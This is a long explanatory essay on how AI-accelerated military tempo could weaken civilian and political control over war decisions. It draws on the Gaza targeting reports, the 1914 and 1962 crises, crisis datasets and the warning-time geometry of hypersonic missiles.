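# Civilian and political control over war decisions when operations speed up

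## What political control of war means and how speed could weaken it

Political control of war is the ability of elected leaders and legislatures to decide whether their country uses force, against whom, how far and for how long. One part of it is civilian control, which means that the armed forces are subordinate to civilian leaders. Both depend on the people in charge having a chance to decide. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, propose targets and guide weapons, and can do this work faster than political bodies can meet.

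An Israeli source said that in the war in Gaza, reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked for bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) takes the figure from reporting by the magazines +972 and Local Call, whose sources were anonymous. A cabinet needs hours to discuss a strike, because ministers have to gather, hear a briefing and argue, and a parliament usually needs days to debate and vote. During a three-hour cabinet meeting, one officer working at the reported pace would review 540 targets.

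The comparison is slightly unfair, since cabinets do not normally review target lists one name at a time. It also mixes three different things. Tempo is the rate at which a military force finds, decides on and carries out actions. Decision time is the interval between a leader learning of a problem and the last moment at which a choice still matters. The third is how leaders use that time, and they may do very little with it. An air force can hit a hundred targets a day in a war whose next major political choice is a month away, and a government with a full week to decide can spend it waiting for better news.

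### Who decides what

In most democracies the head of government and the cabinet decide whether to start a war. The legislature's role ranges from a binding vote to criticizing the decision afterwards. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have repeatedly ordered the use of force without a declaration.

Political leaders choose the aims of the war and, with defence officials and lawyers, settle the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and against whom the military may use force. Commanders then pick most individual targets within those rules, though leaders may decide on a few sensitive ones themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) treat writing these aims and limits as the supreme act of judgement in war, and one that AI can do little to help with because it depends on political preferences and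 moral values.

Escalation means using a new weapon or extending the war to a new territory or a new enemy. Formally, that choice returns to the leaders who started the war. In practice, a ship's captain or an air-defence crew can widen a conflict while following orders exactly. Scholars call this inadvertent escalation when nobody intended the effect on the opponent.

Heads of government and diplomats negotiate the terms for stopping a war, a process called war termination. Legislatures can cut off money or vote on a settlement, and generals have to make the ceasefire hold. Unlike starting a war, ending one usually requires the enemy's agreement.

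### Control before, during and after action

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, held that war is a continuation of policy by other means. If he was right, the political purpose has to govern the fighting throughout, as far as the violence allows, and politicians cannot leave the war to the generals once it starts.

Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist, put more weight on what happens beforehand. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), he argued that civilians should set the ends and give a professional officer corps wide autonomy over the means, and that officers should stay out of politics in return. This arrangement seems to suit fast war fairly well, since politicians set the goal and professionals carry it out, but it works less well when a choice about means has political consequences of its own.

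Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, starts from the problem that a country wants a military strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and obedient enough to do only that. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) found neither Huntington's answer nor that of his rival Morris Janowitz attractive after the Cold War. In *Armed Servants*, Feaver (2003) borrows from economics and treats civilian leaders as principals who hire an agent, the military, and then have to watch it. They delegate to the military, meaning they give it authority to act without asking again each time. The agent "works" when it does what the civilians want and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences, however energetically. In his account, obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish them for shirking. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that,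 under this theory, civilians watch less closely when watching is harder.

In the model, leaders can exercise control at three points. Before action, they can issue pre-set guidance, meaning limits and permissions that apply without further consultation. During action, they can monitor and intervene. Afterwards, they can investigate, reward and punish. For a generation, technology strengthened their control during action. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argued in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that new monitoring tools were reducing American commanders' autonomy, and that commanders could be expected to respond by bargaining tacitly with the president over how much he would commit to a crisis.

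High tempo weakens political control. A live video feed gives a minister control only if the minister can understand the picture and get an order through before the bomb falls. If each target takes 20 seconds, a minister could watch every strike without being able to influence any of them. In Feaver's terms, monitoring has become harder, so one would expect leaders to do less of it and rely more on guidance beforehand and punishment afterwards. Punishment can't deter software, so it has to deter the people who bought it, configured it and told others to keep up with it.

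### How speed could weaken control

The most obvious danger is that leaders have no time to consult anyone. Sometimes the cause is physical, as with a nuclear missile that typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Amoroso and colleagues call this inherent scarcity of time and distinguish it from induced scarcity, which commanders create when they expect people to match the pace of the software. According to the Gaza reporting, target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, and one source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. That pressure came from management rather than from an incoming missile, and a defence minister who disliked it could have changed it.

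Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster software would help with the inherent kind, even if it spotted a launch sooner and left more minutes for the president or prime minister. A detector with an excellent test record can still raise a rare false alarm. Researchers who attack such systems have found mistakes that a human observer would easily avoid, and the software's reasoning is often opaque. With nuclear retaliation at stake, somebody has to check the warning, and the checking may use up the minutes gained. Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements, so it is unclear how much time would be left.

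Leaders who expect to be short of time can delegate in advance. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wants senior leaders to state clearly whether domestic law lets them delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards. Her brief appears in Erskine's (2025) collection of policy advice for the Australian government, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. Instructions written in advance preserve political control only to the extent that the people writing them predicted the situation correctly.

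A subtler danger is nominal approval, where a person signs but lacks the time, knowledge or standing to refuse. Public debate has concentrated on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. US policy requires top Pentagon officials to approve certain weapons of this type. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or options but leaves formal approval to a person. This looks more reassuring, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that the approval can be hollow for several psychological reasons. People under time pressure tend to defer to a computer's advice despite warning signs (automation bias). They stay close to whatever figure or name they saw first, and they overlook what is not on the screen, such as an option the software never listed. Officers also have a personal reason to defer, because they will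 be held responsible if they override the system and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the machine if they go along with it. According to the same press reports, Lavender made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases, so there were mistakes for a careful reviewer to catch.

Their standard for real control requires the person approving to be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, think over its recommendation, judge the likely effects and filter out bad advice, and twenty seconds is too little time to do all of that.

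Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think overloaded staffs are likely instead to bundle many machine recommendations into one approval, approve recommendations with little scrutiny, or quietly alter the settings so that fewer decisions reach them, which would create an illusion of control. They agree with Amoroso and colleagues about the bottleneck but reach the opposite conclusion. Hill and Gerras think human approval will fail in very intense combat and that weapons that kill without it are probably inevitable, whereas Amoroso and colleagues want systems that slow people down at the points where most is at stake.

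All this concerns officers working through target lists, and applying it to a cabinet takes a further argument, which Renic (2026) provides in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*. Suppose that a system tells ministers how likely a war is to succeed. Someone must already have decided what success means, which for Ukraine could be retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and the probability doesn't show which definition was used. Renic's other example is Libya in 2011, where software would surely have correctly forecast a quick NATO victory but missed the country's later collapse.

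Ministers have always chosen among options that somebody else framed, and sometimes only one of those options was sensible. Their usual remedy is to ask a general why he dropped an option. That remedy may now fail, because if opaque software dropped the option, the general may not know that it existed. But Renic's argument is about temptation and doesn't draw on observations of real cabinets. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two contributors to Erskine's collection, see an opportunity in the same tools, which might use large amounts of past and current data to help a leader in a nuclear crisis notice that the adversary is acting out of fear.

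Forces can also commit their leaders to a course of action before the leaders have chosen one. Suppose that an armed drone boat, operating within its rules, fires on a vessel it has classified as hostile, and the vessel turns out to be a coastguard cutter. All thirty of the crew die, and the president of their country must answer to the public. Both governments still have the formal power to hold back, but doing so has become a concession. This can happen without AI. In 1962, Soviet air-defence officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's permission. AI adds new ways for it to happen, and Deeks lists poor training, data poisoned by an enemy, and two AI-driven systems interacting in ways that neither side intended. She also thinks that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error.

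### The reply from institutions

Several scholars think these worries rest on a mistaken picture of what AI does. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as identifying an object in an image, and judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of judgement because the two are used together, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that heavier military reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

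Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI works well where stable institutions supply shared standards, plentiful data and agreement about goals, most of which war lacks. He finds that combat rarely meets nearly all of the eight conditions for automation proposed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. One condition is that what a system has learned should not change quickly, so if AI did speed up war, it would undermine a condition for its own use. Lindsay expects automation to do best in logistics, administration and other routine work, and is skeptical that war at machine speed will arrive.

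This is a good corrective to stories in which robot armies fight without political direction. The forecast about speed is the weaker part of the argument. The reported jump to 100 targets a day came from an ordinary bureaucracy with a steady supply of data, which is the sort of setting where Lindsay expects AI to work, and it happened during a war. His assessment of the technology also dates from 2023.

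The economic argument is more convincing, but it doesn't show that an organisation will use more human judgement when that judgement becomes more valuable. According to the reporting on Gaza, abundant machine predictions made human review scarce, which is consistent with the theory, and the military responded by limiting review to 20 seconds per target.

Where people can define in advance what to do in each situation, Goldfarb and Lindsay see an incentive to concentrate decisions at the top and have machines carry out the commander's wishes. That would favour political control, at least if ministers help to write the instructions. Where people cannot define this in advance, which Goldfarb and Lindsay think is the usual condition of war, judgement spreads downwards and outwards. Junior soldiers end up making political choices, politicians get drawn into tactics, and responsibility spreads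 so widely that nobody can be said to hold it. A war could therefore involve a great deal of human judgement and still escape political control, because the judgements are made by captains and software engineers whom no voter chose. Feaver's question about who watches the agent then applies to a larger number of agents.

### Fast tactics and slow politics

Some defence writers, including Annett in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, published by the US National Defense University, predict that advantages in the quality and speed of decisions will be decisive. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that AI-enabled wars could well drag on. An enemy who cannot win against fast targeting has good reason to hide, feed the system false data, or arrange for each strike to cause a scandal.

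A further reason, according to Lindsay, is that wars end when the parties learn how much each is prepared to suffer, and a side that sends machines reveals little about that. Its opponent may test this by attacking civilians, opening a front where there are no robots, or holding out. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) makes a related argument from history that new weapons have always encouraged illusions of control over war, and that existential wars between technological equals eventually require very large numbers of people. These are predictions from theory and history, and a short war between very unequal opponents might go differently.

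If they are roughly right, speed will put the most pressure on decisions at the start of a war and during sudden escalations. Leaders will seldom be short of time when deciding whether to stop. A legislature that had no say in the first hour may get dozens of chances to vote over the next two years, but by then people will have died, the country will have taken on debt, and ending the war will also require the enemy's agreement.

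## Decision time in 1914, 1962 and other crises

Leaders ran short of time in crises long before militaries used software to propose targets, and scholars often study two cases. In 1914, a little over five weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and a general European war. In October 1962, the American government took six days to decide on and announce its response to Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the crisis ended without a war.

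### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb student shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia 25 days later, on 23 July. It used the time to secure German backing, overcome the Hungarian prime minister's objections, and wait until the French president had left St Petersburg, so that he and the tsar could not agree on a reply in person. Vienna hid its preparations, so the other governments spent much of the month on ordinary business and then faced a quick series of deadlines after the ultimatum.

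| Date (1914) | What governments did | Time they gave for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary presents its ultimatum to Serbia | 48 hours |
| 25 July | Serbia mobilises and accepts most of the terms; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations | |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | |
| 29 July | The tsar approves general mobilisation, then cancels it that evening in favour of a partial one | |
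| 30 July | The tsar orders general mobilisation after all | |
| 31 July | Germany tells Russia to stop mobilising and asks France whether it will stay neutral | 12 hours for Russia, 18 for France |
| 1 August | France and Germany mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia | |
| 2 August | Germany demands passage through Belgium | 12 hours |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium; Britain demands that it withdraw, and goes to war | Until midnight |

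Governments invented most of these deadlines. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, but its own army did not invade until 12 August, so it had no military reason to require an answer by 25 July. Amoroso and colleagues would call this induced scarcity. The short deadline was meant to stop Russia, Britain and France from organising a compromise.

### Did the railways decide?

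The last few days are harder to judge, because by then armies were involved. Mobilising meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier in thousands of trains, on a schedule that staff officers had spent years planning. A country that started late could face an enemy who had already deployed. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that the statesmen had meant to threaten each other, but these schedules left them unable to control where their threats led.

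On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, a telegram from London led the Kaiser to think that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the attempt would produce an armed mob with no supplies. The head of the army's railway section later wrote a book to prove that his trains could have done it. But the Kaiser had no separate plan for an eastern deployment to use that evening because the staff had stopped preparing one in 1913, in peacetime and under no time pressure.

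Marc Trachtenberg, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejects the idea that leaders were trapped into war in 1914. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (winter 1990–91), he argued that the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and the tsar understood that general mobilisation would almost certainly bring war with Germany. They ordered it because they had come to think that war was unavoidable and did not want to begin it at a disadvantage. The generals pushed hard for mobilisation, but on Trachtenberg's reading the civilians knowingly accepted the risk. He returned to the war's origins in an article for H-Diplo/ISSF's *New Light on 1914?* (2017).

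The table above supports Trachtenberg in one respect. The tsar stopped a general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, after a telegram from the Kaiser, and the army obeyed. The schedules had also existed during earlier Balkan crises. In Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the moderator pointed out that governments had managed those crises without a general war. In November 1912, the Russian prime minister had talked the tsar out of mobilising against Austria-Hungary.

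After the cancellation, however, the Russian chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, told Sazonov that once he had the order again he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to reverse it. He evidently thought that political leaders might change their minds if they had a few more hours.

Much of the hurry in 1914 came from a mistaken belief that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. Van Evera (1984) describes how this belief grew in Europe while machine guns, barbed wire and railways were in fact strengthening the defence. A foreign minister who wants another week for diplomacy seems reckless if attackers have the advantage, because each lost day is very dangerous, but he can probably have the week if defenders do. The railways made waiting risky but not impossible, and leaders overestimated the risk.

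### October 1962

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba on Sunday 14 October, and analysts identified them the next day. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, chose not to wake the president with the news. John F. Kennedy said in *President Kennedy's address to the nation about the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) that he received the first hard information on Tuesday at 9 a.m., which is when his decision time began.

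Kennedy had two advantages over the ministers of 1914. Moscow did not know that he knew about the missiles, so nobody was waiting for a reply. The missiles were also unfinished, and intelligence specialists thought they would take about ten more days to be ready, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* describes Kennedy's decision to use the available time, and not be hurried, as possibly momentous.

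Most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards bombing at first. After the morning meeting on 16 October, the Pentagon studied a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department looked for a way to act without surprising the allies. Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* recounts that Kennedy meanwhile kept to his public schedule and presided over a formal lunch. On 17 October, CIA director John McCone proposed giving the Soviets and Cubans 24 hours to start dismantling the missiles and launching a massive surprise strike if they refused.

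By Saturday the 20th a blockade was the main alternative. The National Security Council's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* record General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still arguing for an air strike the following Tuesday. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked whether the United States dared to attack missile sites that were already operational. Taylor replied that leaving them there was the greater risk. Kennedy himself raised the blockade's main weakness, that it would do nothing about the sites under construction and that some fifty missiles would be operational by mid-December.

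By the 21st he had chosen the blockade anyway. Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* lists among his reasons that the CIA was not sure it had found all the missile sites (it had not) and that a surprise attack would have resembled Pearl Harbor. He announced the blockade, which he called a quarantine, on Monday the 22nd.

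The pressure returned at 4 p.m. on 27 October, when, according to Time magazine, the Joint Chiefs recommended attacking Cuba within 36 hours, with 1,080 sorties on the first day. They relied on a CIA estimate that the nuclear warheads had not arrived. Americans learned thirty years later that 162 warheads were already on the island. Nikita Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles.

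Kennedy discussed the Cuban missile crisis that December in *Television and Radio Interview* (The American Presidency Project, 1962). He said about fifteen people had argued for five or six days, frequently changing their minds because every course of action had so many disadvantages. He thought that if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did".

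This is unusually direct testimony about the value of time from the person who made the choice, and the tapes and minutes support it. But he was a politician looking back on a success, and the extra days did not change everyone's mind. The Joint Chiefs wanted an air strike at the start of the week and still wanted it at the end.

*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) offers a different explanation. It traces the arguments of key members of Kennedy's advisory group and finds that a crucial predictor of American choices was whether the Soviets could feasibly retaliate with nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible, because fear of retaliation may have decided the debate and the week may have given the group time to be persuaded by it.

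Very few people took part in that week's deliberations in 1962. Kennedy briefed the leaders of Congress on the Monday, shortly before he spoke on television, and several of them suggested a different course. He thought they would probably have agreed with him if they had gone through the same five days. He may have been right, but he had chosen to keep the deliberations secret, which gave him time to decide and left them only a couple of hours.

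### Holsti's comparison

In *The 1914 Case*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1965) studied how pressure affects leaders' perceptions. He used content analysis, sorting statements into categories and counting them, to study the communications of top policy makers in the weeks before the war. He looked at how they wrote about time as stress rose, how they described the options open to their own country, its allies and its enemies, and how messages flowed between them.

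Time became more prominent in the documents as stress increased. Leaders also tended to believe that they had no alternative to what they were doing, while their opponents were free to stop. This is dangerous because a leader who believes it will wait for the enemy to back down.

Holsti later compared 1914 with the missile crisis. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) reports that in both cases time pressure became increasingly salient, and that leaders under heavy stress cared more about the immediate future than the distant one. Holsti called time pressure probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis".

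Word counts alone can't show that ministers misjudged how little time they had. They may have written more about deadlines on 31 July because the deadlines were closer. And if time pressure rose in both crises but only one ended in war, something else must explain the difference. Possible explanations include nuclear weapons, the number of governments that had to agree, and Kennedy's reading of *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of war in 1914.

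*The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* used a different measure and gives a milder picture of 1962. It scored how far officials recognised several sides of a problem and connected them. American leaders' scores stayed moderate even at the most dangerous moments, so stress evidently did not stop them from weighing alternatives. However, the changes in their scores over time were compatible with a theory in which stress disrupts thinking.

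### Five hundred crises

Two cases can't settle much. Hermann (1969), in *Crisis as Situational Variable*, complained that most research on crises consisted of detailed histories of single crises, written without any need to compare them with others. The International Crisis Behavior project, which Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld ran together for forty years, is the largest attempt to compare crises. Its current edition, *Version 16* (2025), covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, with 1,131 entries for the states involved.

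*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003) includes a state if its highest leaders perceived a threat to basic values, a high probability of military hostilities, and a finite time in which to respond. Older definitions used "short" instead of "finite", but the word was changed because a government can feel pressed by a deadline that is months away. For each state, the dataset records the day on which leaders perceived the trigger, the day on which they settled on their major response, and the number of days between the two, counting the day of the trigger as day 1. It also records the gravity of the threat, the number of political leaders who took part in the decision, and how much violence the state used.

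The dataset measures how long leaders took to respond, but none of the 80 variables in that codebook records the deadline they thought they faced. A cabinet that answered in two days may have had only two days, or it may have had three weeks and lost patience. Paul quotes a better definition from the political scientist John Oneal, who called time short when the period needed to carry out the preferred course is nearly equal to, or greater than, the period available. Six days were enough for Kennedy's group to compare a blockade with an air strike, but would have been too few to raise an army. To apply Oneal's ratio to 512 crises, a researcher would have to estimate both periods for every government, because the codebook includes neither.

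Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, used data on 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 to study when opening moves lead to violence. They found that states are best placed to avoid unwanted escalation if their own moves are non-violent and they can also show relative strength, point to heavy losses the adversary would suffer from fighting, or keep the stakes low. When the stakes are low, the other side is more likely to answer in kind, whether the first move was violent or conciliatory. Their explanatory variables include military spending, alliances, stakes and type of government, but not time. They say in a footnote that the psychological effects of stress and time constraints probably also matter, but they set these aside to concentrate on the characteristics of states. The study therefore cannot show whether rushed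 governments fight more often.

Grouping events into fixed periods, such as days, can also distort estimates of how quickly each side reacts. Klinenberg (2025), in *Timing Is Everything*, simulated a conflict in which each side reacts only to the other's last action, then grouped the actions into fixed periods and ran a standard statistical analysis. The analysis failed to recover the rule that had generated the data and reported effects that lasted many periods. A similar error seems to occur with real attacks. In records of the violence between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, each side tended to respond within a day, but the standard method suggested reactions lasting nearly 40 days. The crisis dataset's smallest unit is a day, so it also gives the same value to a response after ten minutes and a response after ten hours.

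### Time pressure in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can assign deadlines at random. Most have used gambles for small sums of money, and their results conflict.

Kirchler and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, ran experiments with more than 1,700 participants in three countries. Some had to choose within 7 seconds, and others had to wait at least 7 or 20 seconds. The hurried group took more risks when the gamble involved losses and fewer when it involved gains, though the result for losses was more robust. Hurried choices also followed people's own preferences less consistently. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus Fugit*, had instead reported that time pressure made people more cautious about losses and made no difference for gains.

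The findings on losses matter most for crises, because a government under threat is usually choosing between bad outcomes. The first result suggests that a rushed cabinet would gamble, and the second that it would play safe. The greater noise in choices is perhaps the more useful finding, because it does not depend on whether people take more or less risk. But a student with 7 seconds to decide and a few euros at stake is in a position closer to that of the target reviewers in Gaza than to that of a president with a week and fifteen advisers.

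People who know their job well may benefit from time pressure. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research on emergency services in which time pressure pushed experts towards accurate pattern-matching. They recognised the kind of situation they were in and acted without comparing every option. Firefighters can learn to do this because they see many fires. Heads of government have much less chance to learn it, since they face very few crises and hardly any of them has faced more than one nuclear crisis.

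### Slow failures and fast successes

Lyndon Johnson's government took more than half a year to decide on a large ground war in Vietnam. An official working group set out the options in November 1964, and sustained bombing of the North began the following March. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued to Johnson in writing and in person that the United States would probably lose. Johnson listened to his case in another round of meetings in July 1965, then announced on July 28 that the American force would grow from 75,000 to 125,000. More than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war, which the North won in 1975.

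George W. Bush asked for a revised war plan for Iraq in November 2001. Congress authorised the use of force eleven months later, and the invasion began in March 2003, sixteen months after the request. The case for war rested on weapons stockpiles that did not exist. In the final weeks before the invasion, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said his remaining work would take months. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country, the same period that Vienna had given Serbia.

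Paul distinguishes immediate time pressure, at the height of a crisis, from intermediate time pressure, which can build up in a long approach to war when leaders believe they have a limited period to exploit an opportunity or escape a danger. Intermediate pressure can last for up to about three years, so a government can deliberate for a year and still feel that it must act now. Paul's opening example is the elder George Bush before the Gulf War of 1991, who reportedly told General Colin Powell that there was no time politically for a strategy of containing Iraq, because support among allies and voters would fade. Something similar affected Berlin in 1914, where generals expected Russia's rearmament to put Germany at a hopeless disadvantage by 1917.

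Kennedy, too, had made a bad decision slowly. In the December interview, he said that his advisers had been unanimous before the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, which they had discussed for months, and that they had been wrong. He also complained that the State Department had needed many weeks to coordinate a reply to a Soviet note with the British, French and Germans. He thought part of his job was to make government move faster, since otherwise "you can wait while the world collapses".

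In the best-known cases of quick and successful decisions, officers recognised false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

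In both cases, the decisions were made by trained officers, not politicians, so they provide little evidence of how quickly politicians can decide. The officers had to answer a narrow factual question, whether missiles were coming, and could check a second source. The record is also one-sided because it includes only false alarms that did not lead to a launch. Still, both incidents show that a few minutes can be enough when the task is to check a fact and someone has the authority to say that the computer is wrong.

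### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Even if states that respond within a day used violence far more often than states that respond after a month, this would not show that haste causes violence. The gravest threats usually leave the least time, and they would provoke violence at any speed. Two of the codebook's examples show the problem. On 15 May 1948 Arab armies attacked Israel, which had declared its independence the day before, and Israel fought at once. In its fishing dispute with Britain in 1973, Iceland barred RAF aircraft from landing at a base and protested. The difference in the threats, rather than in the time available, explains why Israel went to war and Iceland did not.

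The dataset codes the gravity of the threat, so researchers can compare crises of similar seriousness. This helps only partly because the categories are broad. An invasion that will reach the capital within days may be in the same category as one that will take a month.

A short deadline can also result from a decision to fight. Leaders in Vienna in 1914 and Washington in 2003 had more or less settled on war before they issued their 48-hour ultimatums. The data also leave out some successes. A dispute counts as a crisis only if leaders feel pressed for time, so the data exclude disputes that a government defused before that point, which is one of the best uses of time. Beardsley and colleagues warn of a related selection problem, which is that the crises that occur are not a random sample of those that could have occurred, because a state takes its opponent's visible strength into account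 before starting one.

Comparing the same government at different times avoids some of this. Between 16 and 21 October 1962, the missiles, the president and most of the advisers stayed the same, but the favoured option changed from bombing to a blockade. The gravity of the threat therefore cannot explain the change. New information might explain it, because the advisers learned more about what an air strike could achieve, and learning this took them the week.

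## Hypersonic missiles and leaders' warning time

The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 concerned ballistic missiles, which take about half an hour to fly between continents. Hypersonic missiles would leave leaders only a few minutes over short distances, or in countries that rely on ground radar. Officials and analysts have often warned of such short times since about 2017, but the claim is mostly wrong for an attack between the United States and Russia. The bigger problem there is that leaders may not know what the missile is aimed at.

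### How the missiles fly

A hypersonic missile flies at least five times as fast as sound, or roughly 1.5 km a second at high altitude. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) calls the name misleading because ballistic missiles have flown that fast for more than half a century. Hypersonic missiles differ from ballistic missiles mainly in their flight path.

A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts through space on an arc. Once the engine stops, a computer can estimate where the warhead will land. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) puts the flight time of a missile with a range of 10,000 km at about 35 minutes. Some ballistic warheads can steer as they re-enter the atmosphere, a technology that dates from the 1960s.

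A boost-glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile but re-enters the atmosphere early, levels off at about 50 km and glides to its target without an engine. The air gives it lift, which lets it turn, but also slows it down. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American design. It lost about 1 km a second of speed while levelling off. A glider that started at 6 km a second had slowed to 3 km a second after 6,000 km.

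A hypersonic cruise missile has an air-breathing engine that runs during flight. It flies lower than a glider, usually more slowly and over shorter distances, and can also change course.

### Where the claim comes from

Richard Speier and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published a much-cited report on hypersonic missiles in 2017. Its press release, *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017), warned that these missiles shorten the time a country under attack has to respond, and that if they spread beyond the three countries that had them, other governments might put their forces on hair-trigger alert. Speier said their spread would give nations "an incentive to become trigger-happy".

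The press release compared the new missiles with traditional cruise missiles, which are more than five times slower, and not with ballistic missiles. Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017) then reported that a hypersonic cruise missile could reach its target in as little as six minutes. At 5,000 km an hour, the threshold in RAND's definition, a missile covers 500 km in that time. At twice that speed it covers 1,000 km, so the six-minute figure describes an attack from nearby. Arms Control Association's *An ‘Arms Race in Speed’* gives ten minutes or less and specifies that this refers to regional battles, for example in the Baltic or the South China Sea.

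Later writers repeated the claim without some of these limits. In *Hypersonic Weapons*, a briefing for the US Congress, Sayler (2024) cited the RAND report for the point that ground radar detects the missiles late, and wrote that this leaves decision-makers less time to assess their options. Tracy and Wright quote other writers who thought leaders would not even have time to confirm that an attack was under way.

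Tracy and Wright blame the organisations that build the weapons, which had reason to exaggerate because they wanted funding. That may explain some of the Pentagon's statements, but it doesn't explain RAND's. The RAND study was paid for by a charitable foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, and proposed that the three powers stop exporting the missiles. The idea that hypersonic weapons were uniquely fast was useful both to people who wanted to buy them and to people who wanted to restrict them.

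### What a ground radar can see

The sound part of the claim is geometry. Radar travels in nearly straight lines and the Earth is round, so a low object stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. For a radar at ground level, the distance to the horizon is about √(2Rh), where h is the target's height and R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth is a third larger than it is. With h in metres, the distance in kilometres is then

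d ≈ 4.12 × √h

The radar first detects a glider at an altitude of 40 km when it is 824 km away. If the target is next to the radar and the glider flies straight at it at a constant 3 km a second, the glider arrives 275 seconds later, or about 4.6 minutes.

The rule overstates the distance for a ballistic missile because it is accurate only when the height is tiny compared with the Earth's radius. On an energy-efficient 10,000-km flight, the warhead peaks at about 1,300 km. The rule gives a horizon of 4,700 km for that height, whereas exact geometry gives about 3,800 km. At its peak the warhead is still 5,000 km away, so a radar at the target can't detect it. It comes into view about five minutes later, with about 11 minutes left to fly.

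| Weapon | Height when radar first sees it | Distance from target | Speed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cruise missile | 50 m | 29 km | 0.25 km/s | 1.9 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 25 km | 650 km | 1.7 km/s | 6.4 minutes |
| Glider | 40 km | 824 km | 3 km/s | 4.6 minutes |
| Ballistic missile, 10,000-km flight | 1,200 km | 3,600 km | 5.4 km/s (average over the ground) | 11 minutes |

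These idealised figures use plausible example heights and speeds. Real warning radars are often far forward of what they protect, which adds minutes of warning. They also need enough power to detect a small warhead thousands of kilometres away. Still, a defender with only ground radar loses more than half its warning time if the attacker switches from ballistic missiles to gliders.

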